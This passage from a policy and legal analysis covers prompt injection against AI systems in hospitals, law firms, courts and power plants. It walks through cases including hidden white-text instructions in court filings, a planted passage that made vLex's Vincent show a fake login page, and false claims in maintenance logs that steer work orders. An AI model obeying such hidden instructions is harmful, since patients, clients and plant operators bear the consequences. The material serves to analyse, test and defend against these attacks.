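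The fourth condition requires only that the cardiologist be able to check the recommendation. A provider can meet it by putting the letter on the screen, even if busy cardiologists rarely open the letter. The law exempts the assistant from the FDA's security review because a clinician is there to catch mistakes, but the evidence on manipulated advice suggests that clinicians often miss them.

The exemption makes sense because hospitals use many small programs that look up guidelines or reorganise records, and a full device review of each would be slow and expensive, with little benefit to patients. But the exemption depends on what the software does for an honest user, not on whether strangers can write text that the software reads, which is what exposes the cardiology assistant to injection. A dose calculator that reads only numbers typed by a nurse and an assistant that reads post from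 outside could both be exempt.

Patient-facing AI fits the exemption poorly because it doesn't give its recommendations to a professional. This is one reason to doubt that Doctronic's system falls outside the device rules once it renews prescriptions by itself. For now, the FDA hasn't acted, which has the same practical effect as an exemption.

### When the model changes

A device maker updating its AI would normally have to ask the FDA whether each significant change needs a new review. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker instead describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could introduce. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application.

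How much protection the plan gives depends on its tests. If they measure only accuracy on ordinary cases, an update could make the device easier to attack and still pass. This risk is realistic, since resistance to injection varies widely even between one company's models. A plan for the cardiology assistant should therefore include a set of hostile letters, and someone should add new ones before every update.

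The plan also depends on the maker controlling the changes. If a company rents its model, the supplier may modify or withdraw it, so their contract should at least guarantee notice and enough time to repeat the tests. None of this applies to software outside the device rules, and a provider can replace the model overnight without telling the hospital unless their contract forbids it.

### Privacy law and accreditation

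The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers far more software. It applies to hospitals and to suppliers that handle identifiable patient records for them. Both must assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic records, and periodically evaluate their security measures. The provider of the cardiology assistant therefore probably has duties under the rule even if the assistant isn't a medical device.

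The current rule doesn't require a penetration test. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring one at least every 12 months and a vulnerability scan at least every six. The proposal would also make compulsory many security measures that organisations can now replace with alternatives if they document their reasons. Hospital groups objected to the cost. The department later set a target of May 2026 for a final rule. Under the proposal, organisations would have roughly eight months after the final rule was published to meet most of its requirements. Unless the department moved faster than its schedule, the annual test could not yet be enforceable in early December 2026.

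Even an annual test might miss the hostile letter. A conventional penetration tester would check whether an intruder can get into the records system, and could report no problems because an attacker can send a letter without breaking in. Privacy law also fits some injections better than others. If an injected instruction makes the assistant reveal another patient's record, the hospital has an obvious confidentiality problem. If the instruction changes an urgency grade, the hospital could call that a threat to the integrity of records, but a reader of the rule might just as easily see a clinical error. A risk assessment led by the privacy office is likely to concentrate on improper disclosure.

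Accreditation does little to make hospitals test their AI systems. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, assess its security, monitor its quality after installation and report safety events confidentially. The recommendations are useful, but they were voluntary when published, and they leave each hospital to decide whether assessing security includes attacking the system.

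Some hospitals may not test their AI tools because their security staff don't know the tools are in use. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The survey covered 250 people and was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals, so it may exaggerate the problem.

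### Who could be liable for one hostile letter

Suppose a referral letter describes a patient who fainted while running. A hidden line in the letter makes the AI assistant omit the fainting from its summary and grade the case as routine. The cardiologist accepts the grade without opening the letter, and the patient has a cardiac arrest while waiting for an appointment. The sender is unknown, so the family sues the others involved. The outcome would depend on the state and the facts, but US negligence law suggests the likely arguments.

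#### The cardiologist

A court would ask whether a reasonably careful cardiologist would have done the same. The family would argue that the letter mentioned the fainting and was one click away. The cardiologist could answer that the hospital introduced the assistant so that staff would not have to read every letter, and that colleagues worked the same way. The second point could matter a great deal, because courts usually judge doctors by the practice of competent colleagues.

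Evidence that physicians rarely notice manipulated advice would help the cardiologist's defence, because it suggests that missing a subtle deception is not unusually careless. But it doesn't excuse someone who never looked at the source. The cardiologist could also point to the legal risk of overruling an AI. Nothing obliged the cardiologist to test the assistant, and an individual physician would rarely have the access or skill to do so.

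#### The hospital

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of physicians it employs, and less often for that of independent contractors. In many states it can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing equipment or organising care. The family would ask whether anyone had assessed the assistant, whether staff had enough time to read letters, and whether the hospital recorded how often staff read them.

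The hospital could reply that no rule required it to test its system with hostile letters and that few other hospitals did, which would help but is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court found tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A family could make the same argument about a cheap test for a risk that security organisations had publicised for years. As hospitals read more about prompt injection, it becomes harder for them to call such an attack unforeseeable.

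#### The developer

The family could accuse the developer of negligence or of selling a defective product, although courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The developer would probably argue that it sold an aid to a trained professional, who had the final say, and that a stranger's deliberate attack caused the harm. Courts often accept the second argument when the attack was unforeseeable, but a developer that sells software for reading strangers' letters would struggle to show that this one was. A report from its own tests showing that it knew about the weakness and did nothing would be damaging, while a record of tests and repairs would support a claim of reasonable care.

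This gives developers an incentive to avoid testing, because a test that finds a flaw also creates evidence against them. The incentive weakens as the risk becomes better known, because not knowing about the flaw then looks negligent too. A clear legal duty to test would remove most of the incentive.

The device exemption can weaken the developer's defense in court. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval through the agency's strictest process blocks many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market through less strict routes, which usually leave such claims open, and the developer of an exempt assistant has no FDA decision to cite. The developer avoids the FDA's security tests but may have to defend its own choice of tests to a jury.

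The contract between the hospital and the developer may decide who ultimately pays. It might require one to cover the other's losses, or cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. The company that supplies the underlying model has a separate contract with the developer. These contracts don't normally stop the family from suing, but a low cap could leave the hospital paying for a weakness that only the developer could have fixed.

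#### Proving what happened

The family first has to show that the hidden line caused the wrong grade, because the altered summary would look like an ordinary model mistake. The hospital would need to have kept the original file, the text the assistant extracted from it, the version of the model and the answer. If it kept only a scanned image of the page, the invisible text may be gone. With the full records, investigators could run the letter through the model with and without the line, several times each because the model's answers vary.

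### How Utah assigns responsibility

It is easier to work out who answers for a mistake in the Utah pilots. Doctronic supplies the AI, runs the service and employs the physicians, so one company has most of the roles that three parties share in the clinic's case. The state requires participants to carry insurance against harm from AI or hold enough money to cover it. Patients keep their usual right to sue.

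One early gap was that Doctronic's terms of service, as Mello noted, disclaimed liability for harm caused by its products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which sets the terms for Nolla, forbids such disclaimers for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also requires that the state see the user terms before launch. The state now describes a ban on broad disclaimers as a condition for all participating companies.

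The physician's position is less clear. The state says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". Yet in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. A patient could still sue that physician for malpractice, but the physician would not face the usual disciplinary risk for a renewal they had never seen. This removes one reason a physician might have insisted on a test.

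### Dividing the work of testing

Insurance and the right to sue make it more likely that an injured patient is compensated. They also give companies a financial reason to test, but a weak one if attacks are rare or hard to prove. In the clinic's case, the developer may have no obligations to the FDA, the hospital must assess risks but doesn't have to stage an attack, and the cardiologist only has to practise carefully. All three could meet their written obligations without anyone testing the system with a hostile letter.

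*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a clearer division of responsibility. Before a model enters clinical use, its vendor would document where its training data came from. The hospital's IT security team would verify that record and check that someone had tested the model for hidden tampering. A clinical governance committee would oversee tests of its medical reasoning. Once the model was in use, the hospital would verify users, screen what they send, restrict the model's actions and have a person approve important changes.

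This viewpoint article does not test the scheme, and it assigns the checks for tampering more precisely than those for prompt injection. Goh and colleagues treat injection mainly as a threat to manage after installation, with filters and human approval. A hostile letter is designed to get past those defences, so someone also needs to attack the whole system before patients depend on it.

A hospital can use its purchase contract to divide testing and liability with the developer, without waiting for a new rule. The developer is best placed to test the assistant against a large and changing collection of hostile letters, before sale and after every change of model, and to give the hospital the results, including the failures. Only the hospital can test its own post room, permissions and staff, using invented patients. The contract could also require the developer to keep the logs needed to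 reconstruct an incident, and exclude from any liability cap the failures that the agreed tests would have found. A small rural clinic has little power to negotiate these terms and may have no security staff to run its half of the tests. It would probably have to rely on a larger hospital's results or a shared testing service, and would still need to check for itself whether anyone opens the letters.

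## Law: hidden instructions, client confidences and the integrity of filings

A law firm may use an assistant built on a language model to summarise documents, many of which come from people who want its client to lose. Litigation therefore gives somebody a motive for prompt injection in almost every case, whereas most of a hospital's letters come from people who want the patient to recover. Litigation also has a deterrent that the cardiology clinic lacks, because lawyers and litigants sign what they file and a judge can punish them.

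The best-documented incidents come from Connecticut, Brazil and the legal research company vLex. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) compares them by whether anything inspected the document before a model read it and by what the model could do with its output.

### A Connecticut filing that no AI read

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion for default judgment in the Connecticut Superior Court. The motion contained tiny white text on a white page instructing any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the motion and correct a clerk's earlier ruling against Elliott. Judge Walter Spader was reading on paper and noticed that the motion had more white space than Elliott's other filings.

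Spader ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text. Elliott then hid more text, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon clip. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott called the original text an "audit" with only two possible outcomes. Either the court had no AI and nobody would find the instruction, or the instruction would confirm that an AI had processed the document. This leaves out a third possibility, that a model would follow the instruction and recommend the ruling Elliott wanted. A harmless marker would have detected a model without telling it to favor one side. Spader did not believe the explanation.

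Spader's decision of 6 August, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* (No. AAN-CV-25-6066141-S), appears to be the first in which a US court punished a prompt injection. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". A filing is a message to the court and to the other side, and both must be able to see all of it. Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, which is an approach to a judge that the opponent cannot see or answer. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes much of his reasoning.

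Elliott can continue the lawsuit but must now file on paper and in person. Elliott objected that faint grey text could survive printing and scanning. It probably could, though white text would not, so the sanction makes another attempt harder but not impossible.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about the hidden text, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This fits the low attack success rates that developers report for their leading models. But it was a single run, with no comparison against a copy without the hidden text, and a model's account of what influenced its output is weak evidence.

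Spader himself used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian judgment and a Westlaw tool to help check his authorities while writing the decision. Neither tool reviewed a party's filing, so this is consistent with what he wrote about the court. But it shows that a judge can keep filings away from AI and still give it documents other people wrote. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* cites a December 2025 survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded reported using AI. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, but Lee and Wood are right that "our court does not use AI" will not protect a court for long.

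### A Brazilian court that screened its filings

The judgment that Spader translated came from the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará. A worker was claiming R$842,500.87 for severance, overtime and hazardous work, according to OAB-MT, another state's bar association. The court uses Galileu, an AI system that a regional labour court developed and a national council extended to labour courts across the country.

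Galileu detected hidden commands in the claim, alerted the judge and blocked the suspicious text. The judge then checked the text himself, according to *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), a decision of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration. On 12 May 2026 he fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar.

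Most accounts treat Galileu as the target, but Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) describes the hidden text as an instruction to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. A judge's assistant would not prepare a defence, but the employer's lawyers might well use AI to draft one. If they were the target, the court's screening caught an attack meant for lawyers who may have had no screening themselves. The employer never filed a defence, so the case does not show whether the attack would have worked.

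One detection also can't show how many hidden instructions Galileu misses. Days later, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice announced that it had found similar petitions among its own cases. Zeller, in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, observes that the manipulation in Connecticut and Parauapebas was discovered as soon as a person or a suitable system looked. But only the attempts that somebody noticed are on record, so they can't show that looking is enough to find hidden instructions.

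### A false login page in Vincent

Vincent is vLex's AI research assistant. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use vLex's platform, according to Lee and Wood. In December 2025 researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that a passage hidden in an uploaded document could make Vincent expose a lawyer's password to an attacker. *CaseBreak* describes how the lawyer asked an ordinary question about the document and Vincent's answer made the browser display a fake vLex login page. The page would have sent any password typed there to the attacker.

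PromptArmor thought a more serious attack was possible because code in Vincent's answers could also run in the browser. An attacker might have taken over a lawyer's session and read client documents, and the code could have run again each time someone reopened the saved conversation. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them. PromptArmor sells risk reports on legal AI products, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing its demonstration, but vLex's fixes suggest that the danger was real.

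The flaw lay partly in the model and partly in Vincent's web page, which treated the model's answer as working code when it could have shown it as plain text. Ordinary software can correct the page's fault, so this kind of harm is much easier to prevent than a slanted summary.

PromptArmor also advised firms to stop staff from uploading unverified documents from the internet. This is sensible for articles found online but doesn't help with the other side's evidence, which a litigator has to read. PromptArmor's advice to keep untrusted documents in a separate, restricted collection is more practical.

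### Which failure is the most dangerous

| Incident | Inspection before a model read the document | What the output could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, July 2026 | A judge reading on paper | Nothing, because no model reviewed filings | Elliott lost the right to file electronically |
| Parauapebas, May 2026 | Galileu's screening, then the judge | At most, influence what the judge read | Fine and referral to the bar |
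| Vincent, December 2025 | None that stopped the hidden passage | Show a false login page and perhaps expose client documents | vLex repaired the flaws |

Lee and Wood conclude that the courtroom injection was by far the least dangerous, and they advise firms to rank their AI tools by what the tools can execute instead of what they can read. This is good advice for stolen passwords and leaked documents, and it also fits an assistant that can send email. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, warn about agents that combine sensitive data, untrusted documents and a way to send information out. Sensitive data and untrusted documents are hard to avoid in legal work, so a firm would usually do best to restrict the agent's ability to send information out.

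The ranking works less well for bad advice. Suppose a two-lawyer firm defends an employer against a former employee, using an AI assistant that can only read the claim and draft a defence. A hidden line like the one in Parauapebas makes the draft accept a forged timesheet. The lawyers file it, and the employer loses a case it should have won. Yet this assistant is among the safest the firm could buy on Lee and Wood's ranking. A careful user might notice something odd about a false login page, but a weak defence is harder to spot because it looks like many other defences.

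Patent applications could be more attractive targets. US patent examiners use an AI similarity tool to search applications, and applicants pay a surcharge unless they file in a word-processing format. Bush and Gray warn that a competitor can legally add older publications to an applicant's file, and that one of these could contain hidden text. Applicants have a strong reason not to hide instructions themselves, because a court can make the patent unenforceable if it finds deliberate deception on a point that decided the application.

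### What lawyers owe clients and courts

A manipulated summary can raise a professional conduct issue because lawyers are responsible for work they delegate to people or AI systems. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and each state adopts its own version. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the rules apply to generative AI.

#### Competence

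Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to represent clients competently, and under a comment to the rule they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Under Opinion 512, they must have a reasonable understanding of the AI tool they use, though they need not become AI experts, and must check its output as far as the task requires.

Under the opinion, a lawyer on a large job who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of the contracts, and found them accurate, may not need to read the rest. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, but it fails against injection, as clinical validation does, because the sample would probably contain only documents without hidden instructions. The employer's lawyers could follow this procedure correctly and still miss the timesheet.

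Bush and Gray write that failing to screen documents or verify important outputs "may" breach the duty of competence. They are right to hedge, since no US court seems to have disciplined a lawyer for falling victim to a hidden instruction.

#### Confidentiality

Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Whether efforts are reasonable depends partly on the sensitivity of the information and the cost of protecting it. A firm that lost client files through a flaw like Vincent's would not automatically have broken the rule, particularly if the supplier had hidden the flaw from the firm. Under an earlier ABA opinion, the firm would still have to tell current clients about a breach that affected their important confidential information.

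Opinion 512 concentrates on a different kind of leak, in which a lawyer gives client information to a tool that may learn from it and reveal it to others. A firm can address that risk by choosing a supplier that promises not to train on its data, but such a promise would not have protected against the false login page.

#### Supervision

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make partners and supervising lawyers responsible for reasonable oversight of other lawyers and outside help, including software suppliers. US courts already apply shared responsibility to AI mistakes. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined a New York lawyer who had drafted an AI-assisted brief. It did not fine the local lawyer who worked with her, but ordered both to circulate the decision and their updated AI policies to local organisations.

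Using a tool made for lawyers doesn't remove the duty. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Sanctions Order* (2025) concerned a lawyer whose brief contained false citations from Descrybe.AI, a legal research product. No attacker was involved, but a lawyer misled by a hidden instruction would find it about as hard to blame the software.

#### Candour and fairness

Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court, and Rule 3.4 requires fairness to the opponent. A lawyer who hides instructions in a filing probably breaks both, as well as a general ban on conduct that harms the administration of justice. A lawyer who unknowingly repeats a falsehood from a manipulated summary has not broken Rule 3.3, but must correct any important false statement once they discover it.

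None of these rules bound Elliott, who is not a lawyer. Spader relied on the good-faith certification that every filer makes and on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings. In some places, bars discipline lawyers quickly. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that a Brazilian state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer over an alleged prompt injection before it had received the court's formal notice.

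### Rules that check only the answer

Spader argued that rules about AI have concentrated on preventing false output, such as invented cases, whereas Elliott had corrupted the input. Spader wrote that "a framework built to catch unreliable output" does not naturally reach someone who manipulates what goes in.

Section 4-9 of Connecticut's Practice Book took effect on 23 June 2026, weeks before Elliott's motion. It requires anyone who uses generative AI to write or edit a filing to independently verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence the AI produces. *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, from Mealey's, reports that a court can end the case of someone who fails to do so. Under the rule, neither the court nor its clerks have to check filings for compliance.

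Elliott could have complied with the verification duty, which applies only to people who use AI to prepare a document. Elliott could have typed the hidden text by hand above genuine citations. The duty would not help the employer's lawyers either. They could confirm that every case cited in their draft exists and is described accurately without learning that the draft had left out their best argument.

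Spader's claim is slightly too strong, because Section 4-9 also treats every filing as a representation that the filer has made good-faith efforts to meet professional and legal obligations about AI. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Spader himself found the hidden text "irreconcilable" with the certification required of filers. The rule therefore helped him somewhat in punishing the person who planted the instruction, but it does much less for the person whose AI assistant reads it.

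Other US policies have similar gaps. The federal court in Connecticut warns litigants that it will not tolerate invented authorities. The state's higher courts adopted their own rules in July 2026, and Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors* also describes these in terms of filers' mistakes. New York's state courts go a little further with an October 2025 policy, listed in law firm Ropes & Gray's survey of court rules, that limits judges and staff to approved AI tools, requires training, and requires users to review output for accuracy and bias. Approval alone does not show that anyone has tried to attack a tool, though the courts could make an adversarial test a condition of approval.

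Spader wanted lawyers to do more than the rule requires. Alston & Bird, another law firm, quotes his view that they must "know and … review what they feed into these systems". That is easy for a ten-page motion, but when an opponent hands over 50,000 documents, the firm uses AI because it cannot read them all. Software can compare the visible page with the text that a model would receive and report any difference. Bush and Gray recommend this, but point out that scanned documents and accessibility features often contain legitimate hidden text, so someone still has to check the differences the software reports. The comparison also can't catch a misleading sentence that is visible on the page.

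### Brazil's plan for its own courts

Brazil does have a policy on input. In June 2026 its National Council of Justice (CNJ) unanimously approved *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), which recommends that the country's courts treat every filing as untrusted data and separate what a reader can see from anything hidden or odd. Courts should preserve the suspicious part rather than silently delete it, because it may be evidence. They should also record which page it came from and note the discovery in the case file so that the parties learn of it. Judges remain free to decide whether to punish anyone.

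The CNJ also recommends checking the model's output. Software outside the model should block passwords and confidential data, and a summarising tool should not produce text that reads like a judgment. A summary should cite the page that supports each point. The CNJ calls output filters necessary but "not sufficient", because a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has shaped it.

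This answers Spader's objection better than any of the US rules. It also includes adversarial testing, in which auditors would run petitions, scans and databases containing hidden or malicious material through the whole system, including the software that extracts text for the model. Sinapses, a national register of court AI, would hold each system's test history. New contracts would include minimum protections against attack, and courts would adjust existing contracts gradually.

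The CNJ sorts its measures into initial, recommended and advanced, and the weakness is that red teaming and regular adversarial audits come last. A court could run a filter for hidden text for years without learning how much it misses. The CNJ chose this order because it fears that courts told to do everything at once would produce paperwork instead of security. It also warns that very short tests can create false confidence. Even so, testing the filter on a few dozen altered petitions would take little effort and would show whether it catches the obvious attempts. Courts could leave longer, adaptive tests until they have the staff.

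Brazilian courts disagree about how far a judge's care can be relied on to prevent manipulation by AI. CIJMG (2026), guidance from the courts of Minas Gerais, calls the judge's conduct when using AI the most effective barrier against manipulation. The CNJ thinks human review becomes a formality in busy courts unless judges have training, logs and references to the source. The evidence on physicians favours the CNJ's view, since most of them noticed nothing when a manipulated model led them into a harmful choice. Judges may be more suspicious readers than doctors because they regularly hear two sides contradict each other, but nobody seems to have tested that.

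Guidance is also spreading between courts. In *Nota Técnica 24/2026*, the state courts of Acre (TJAC) adopted both the Minas Gerais guidance and a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection. *Prompt Injection em Petições e o Paradoxo da Integridade Processual*, an academic paper, argues that a court that fails to detect hidden instructions itself breaches Brazil's rules on judicial AI. If judges accepted that argument, courts would have a strong reason to test their systems. The argument seems too strict for an attack that no reasonable test would have found.

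### Who could require a test

A US state bar licenses lawyers, not products, so it cannot order vLex to hire a red team. It could state in an ethics opinion that competent lawyers should ask for adversarial test results before they trust a tool with an opponent's documents. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to produce those results.

Bars can also review products, as Nevada's has done. *AI Product Review for Solo Practitioners and Small Firms* (Aldous, Hooge and colleagues, 2024) gave Vincent 36.5 points out of 50 across ten criteria. Vincent received 4 out of 5 for privacy and security because of its compliance with European privacy law, its encryption and policies, and its certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages information security. The review reports no attack on Vincent.

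A year later PromptArmor found the false login page. The Nevada reviewers may have used an earlier version without that flaw, so the discovery doesn't prove their score wrong. But nothing they describe could have revealed such a flaw if it had been there. An ISO 27001 certificate is evidence of how a company manages security, but a company that manages it carefully can still sell a product that follows hidden instructions. The review was useful on cost and ease of use, but a reader from a small firm could easily have taken the security score to mean more than it did.

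Buyers have more direct power over suppliers than bar associations do. Lee and Wood suggest asking a supplier what its tool removes from an uploaded file, what it flags, and where it records the flag. Bush and Gray would also ask whether the supplier tests for indirect injection and how it reports vulnerabilities. These questions are useful, but a supplier can answer them without providing evidence. A firm learns more by asking for the latest test results, including the failures, the number of attempts allowed, the age of the attacks, and whether the test covered the whole product or only the model. Tests of a drafting tool should include attempts to weaken a legal argument, because a test for data theft alone would miss the harm in the employer's case.

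Large firms and court systems can insist on such answers, but a two-lawyer firm mostly can't, and it has less time to read an opponent's documents in full. A shared test would suit small firms better. A bar could commission an independent tester for the few products that most of its members use, and publish the results after suppliers had fixed any serious flaws. This would cost more than reviewing suppliers' policies, but one test of each new version could serve thousands of firms.

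Court screening protects everyone who later receives the same filing, as long as the court tells them what it found. It does not cover letters between lawyers, evidence exchanged before trial or articles found online, the kind of document used in PromptArmor's demonstration. Courts could still set an example with their own purchases, because a supplier that has tested a product for a national court system can offer the same evidence to private firms.

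Malpractice insurers have a financial interest in adversarial testing of legal AI. They could ask about it on application forms, charge more to firms that don't test their tools, or refuse to cover losses from tools outside an approved list. Cyber insurers put similar pressure on businesses to adopt multi-factor authentication after a wave of ransomware claims. It is unclear whether any malpractice insurer yet does this for legal AI, and Bush and Gray mention insurers only among the parties to notify after an incident. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and manipulated summaries may produce few claims because clients rarely discover them.

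Legislatures could encourage testing without requiring it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, Connecticut's 2026 AI law offers a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, discover a violation through red teaming, repair it within 60 days and notify the state's attorney general. This gives companies less reason to fear that testing will only create evidence against them. The law covers matters such as employment decisions and labels for AI-generated content, so it probably doesn't apply to a tool that drafts a poor defence. A similar provision for legal products would reward suppliers that look for hidden-text failures before an opponent does.

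The employer's lawyers do not have to wait for any of this. Before buying the assistant, they could ask the supplier's permission to run an invented claim through it, several times with a hidden instruction to concede a disputed document and several times without. If the assistant drafts a weaker defence when the instruction is there, they know they must read every claim themselves. If it doesn't, they have ruled out a problem only with that instruction, and should still read the claims that matter most.

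## Critical infrastructure: testing AI connected to physical equipment

Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. A typical controller repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a set value and adjusts a valve. Engineers at a power station worry first about hurting someone and then about keeping the electricity on, while office IT staff worry mostly about stolen data. The station's equipment may run for 30 years on software that the maker stopped updating long ago. Office staff can usually restart a computer to install an update, but the engineers often have to wait for a planned shutdown before they change anything, because an unplanned stop is expensive and can cut off customers.

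### AI that advises and AI that acts

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies in seven countries. It separates passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. With active AI, a problem can escalate before an operator knows about it.

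Most AI used close to machinery is an older type of predictive model, such as one that detects early signs of a failing part. According to CISA, language models typically run in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. There they don't control equipment directly, but their output can still reach the plant as a maintenance plan or work order.

Researchers have also connected language models more directly to machinery. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that control a modular production system through a digital twin, a software counterpart of the equipment that exchanges data with it. The agents use data from the twin to follow what is happening and send back commands that the machinery carries out.

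Many systems fall between these extremes. In *ADMITBench*, a framework for evaluating industrial AI advice, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) define three levels of authority. An advisory system can explain a fault and recommend checks, a supervised one can propose limited changes for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous one can act within a fixed set of actions and limits. They also point out that an AI can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose a dangerous response, for example because it relies on a broken sensor or skips a mandatory step. A supplier's figure for diagnostic accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the system's actions are safe.

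### A false entry in a maintenance log

Suppose an older power station burns gas to boil water for a steam turbine. If the water in the boiler gets too low while the burners are on, the metal overheats and can burst. Operators watch a level gauge with an alarm. The station also has a low-water trip, a separate sensor and controller that cut off the fuel if the level falls too far. Technicians test the trip once a year. A mechanical relief valve protects the boiler against high pressure.

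A control-room assistant built on a language model reads the maintenance log, which includes reports from contractors. An attacker who has taken over a contractor's email account sends a report with a hostile passage. In it, the attacker falsely tells any AI reading the report that the gauge reads low because of a fault and that this year's test of the trip is complete.

If the assistant can only summarise, the harm depends on what the operator does. The operator might dismiss a real alarm after reading a summary that says to expect low readings. But the gauge still shows the true level, and the trip still cuts off the fuel if the operator does nothing.

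If the assistant can draft work orders, the false claims can still affect the plant after the shift ends. For example, it might draft a job to recalibrate a gauge that was working properly and close the order for the trip's yearly test. If a busy supervisor signs both, the gauge will read too high after the recalibration, and a fault in the trip could go unnoticed for another year.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested a very similar task, in which five models turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. The researchers added hostile text either to the documents or to the end of the prompt. The attacks succeeded in 64% of trials overall, in 97% when they supplied a false fact, and in 27% when they told the model to leave something out.

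These rates probably overstate the danger from the best current models. Four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used synthetic documents. The 97% also combines both ways of delivering the attack. Across all six industrial tasks, attacks hidden in a document succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 73% for those added to the prompt. The fifth model was a version of Claude Sonnet, though the paper gives two version numbers for it. Only 11% of all attacks succeeded against it, but 45% of those that supplied a false fact did. Medical tests also found that a model trained to ignore hidden commands may still treat a false statement as true.

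Watson and colleagues recommend comparing such claims with several sources. The station could do this with little extra work if the trip's controller keeps its own record of each activation. The maintenance software could then keep a test order open unless that record includes a test on the right day.

If the assistant can change settings, it can affect the equipment without anyone believing its summary or signing an order. For example, it might estimate that the boiler holds more water than the gauge shows and reduce the supply. The water level then falls, the low-water trip cuts off the fuel, and the turbine stops.

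#### Which safeguards would hold

The trip and the relief valve protect the boiler in all three cases because neither reads the log or takes commands from the assistant. Engineers call such safeguards independent. The cardiology clinic has no comparable safeguard to protect a patient once the cardiologist accepts a wrong grade.

However, the trip is independent of the assistant only if the assistant's network account cannot change the trip's settings. Attackers have reached safety controllers before, in 2017, when they used malware known as Triton at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

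Independent safeguards also need maintenance. A trip can fail without anyone noticing until technicians test it or the boiler needs it. An assistant that only handles paperwork can therefore weaken a safeguard it has no electronic connection to.

Finally, most of these safeguards protect people and equipment by shutting something down. In the last case, the trip worked as intended, but the station stopped producing electricity. That could help an attacker cause a blackout, although the grid keeps reserves to cover the loss of a single station. A hospital's power supply or a town's water system may have smaller reserves.

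### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Plants should send data out to the AI without giving it permanent inbound access, and should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should ask suppliers to disclose where a product contains AI, to provide a way to switch it off, and to report any finding that it can give improper advice.

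The boiler assistant could satisfy much of this advice, by receiving exported data and having a supervisor approve its drafts, and still close the trip's test order. The station would also have to recognise that an administrative order can be a safety decision, which is easy to miss.

The guidance names prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, but its section on testing doesn't mention it. That section describes operators starting on equipment built for testing, moving to more realistic systems outside production, and only then testing in the live plant. Regular AI red teaming appears elsewhere, in an example about monitoring a predictive maintenance system. All of the guidance is voluntary.

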